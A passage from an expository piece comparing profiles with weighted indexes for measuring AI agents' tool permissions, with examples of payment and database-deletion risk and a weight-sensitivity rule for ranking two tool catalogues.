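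Developers could manipulate a profile in the same way if it counted tools. Someone promoting a product can also quote the most flattering row, and a hurried reader will probably form an overall impression anyway, using weights that nobody has written down. An index at least makes its weights public, so others can criticize them.

A profile can't be used to rank two agents when each is worse in a different way. If one agent can spend 5,000 euros and another can delete a customer database, a company with time to review only one has to decide which risk matters more to it. A shop that could rebuild its database in an hour might worry more about the money, while a hospital would almost certainly review the agent that can delete the database.

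The profile is the better main result for a public measure of agents' reach, because readers have different priorities and can apply their own weights to it. An index is more useful inside an organization that has agreed on its priorities and can see which permissions its agents hold. The index should still come with the separate counts and a warning about risky combinations, so that people don't overlook a dangerous agent because its total is low.

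Anyone who publishes an index can also say how far the weights would have to change to reverse a ranking. For the two catalogues, Y ranks higher whenever:

w(email) + w(cloud) + w(payment) > 40 × w(lookup)

Readers can then accept or reject the ranking without agreeing on each tool's exact weight. Someone who thinks cloud administration alone is worse than 40 lookups will put Y first, whatever the other two weights are. If a small change in the weights would reverse the order, the publisher can report the two catalogues as unranked.
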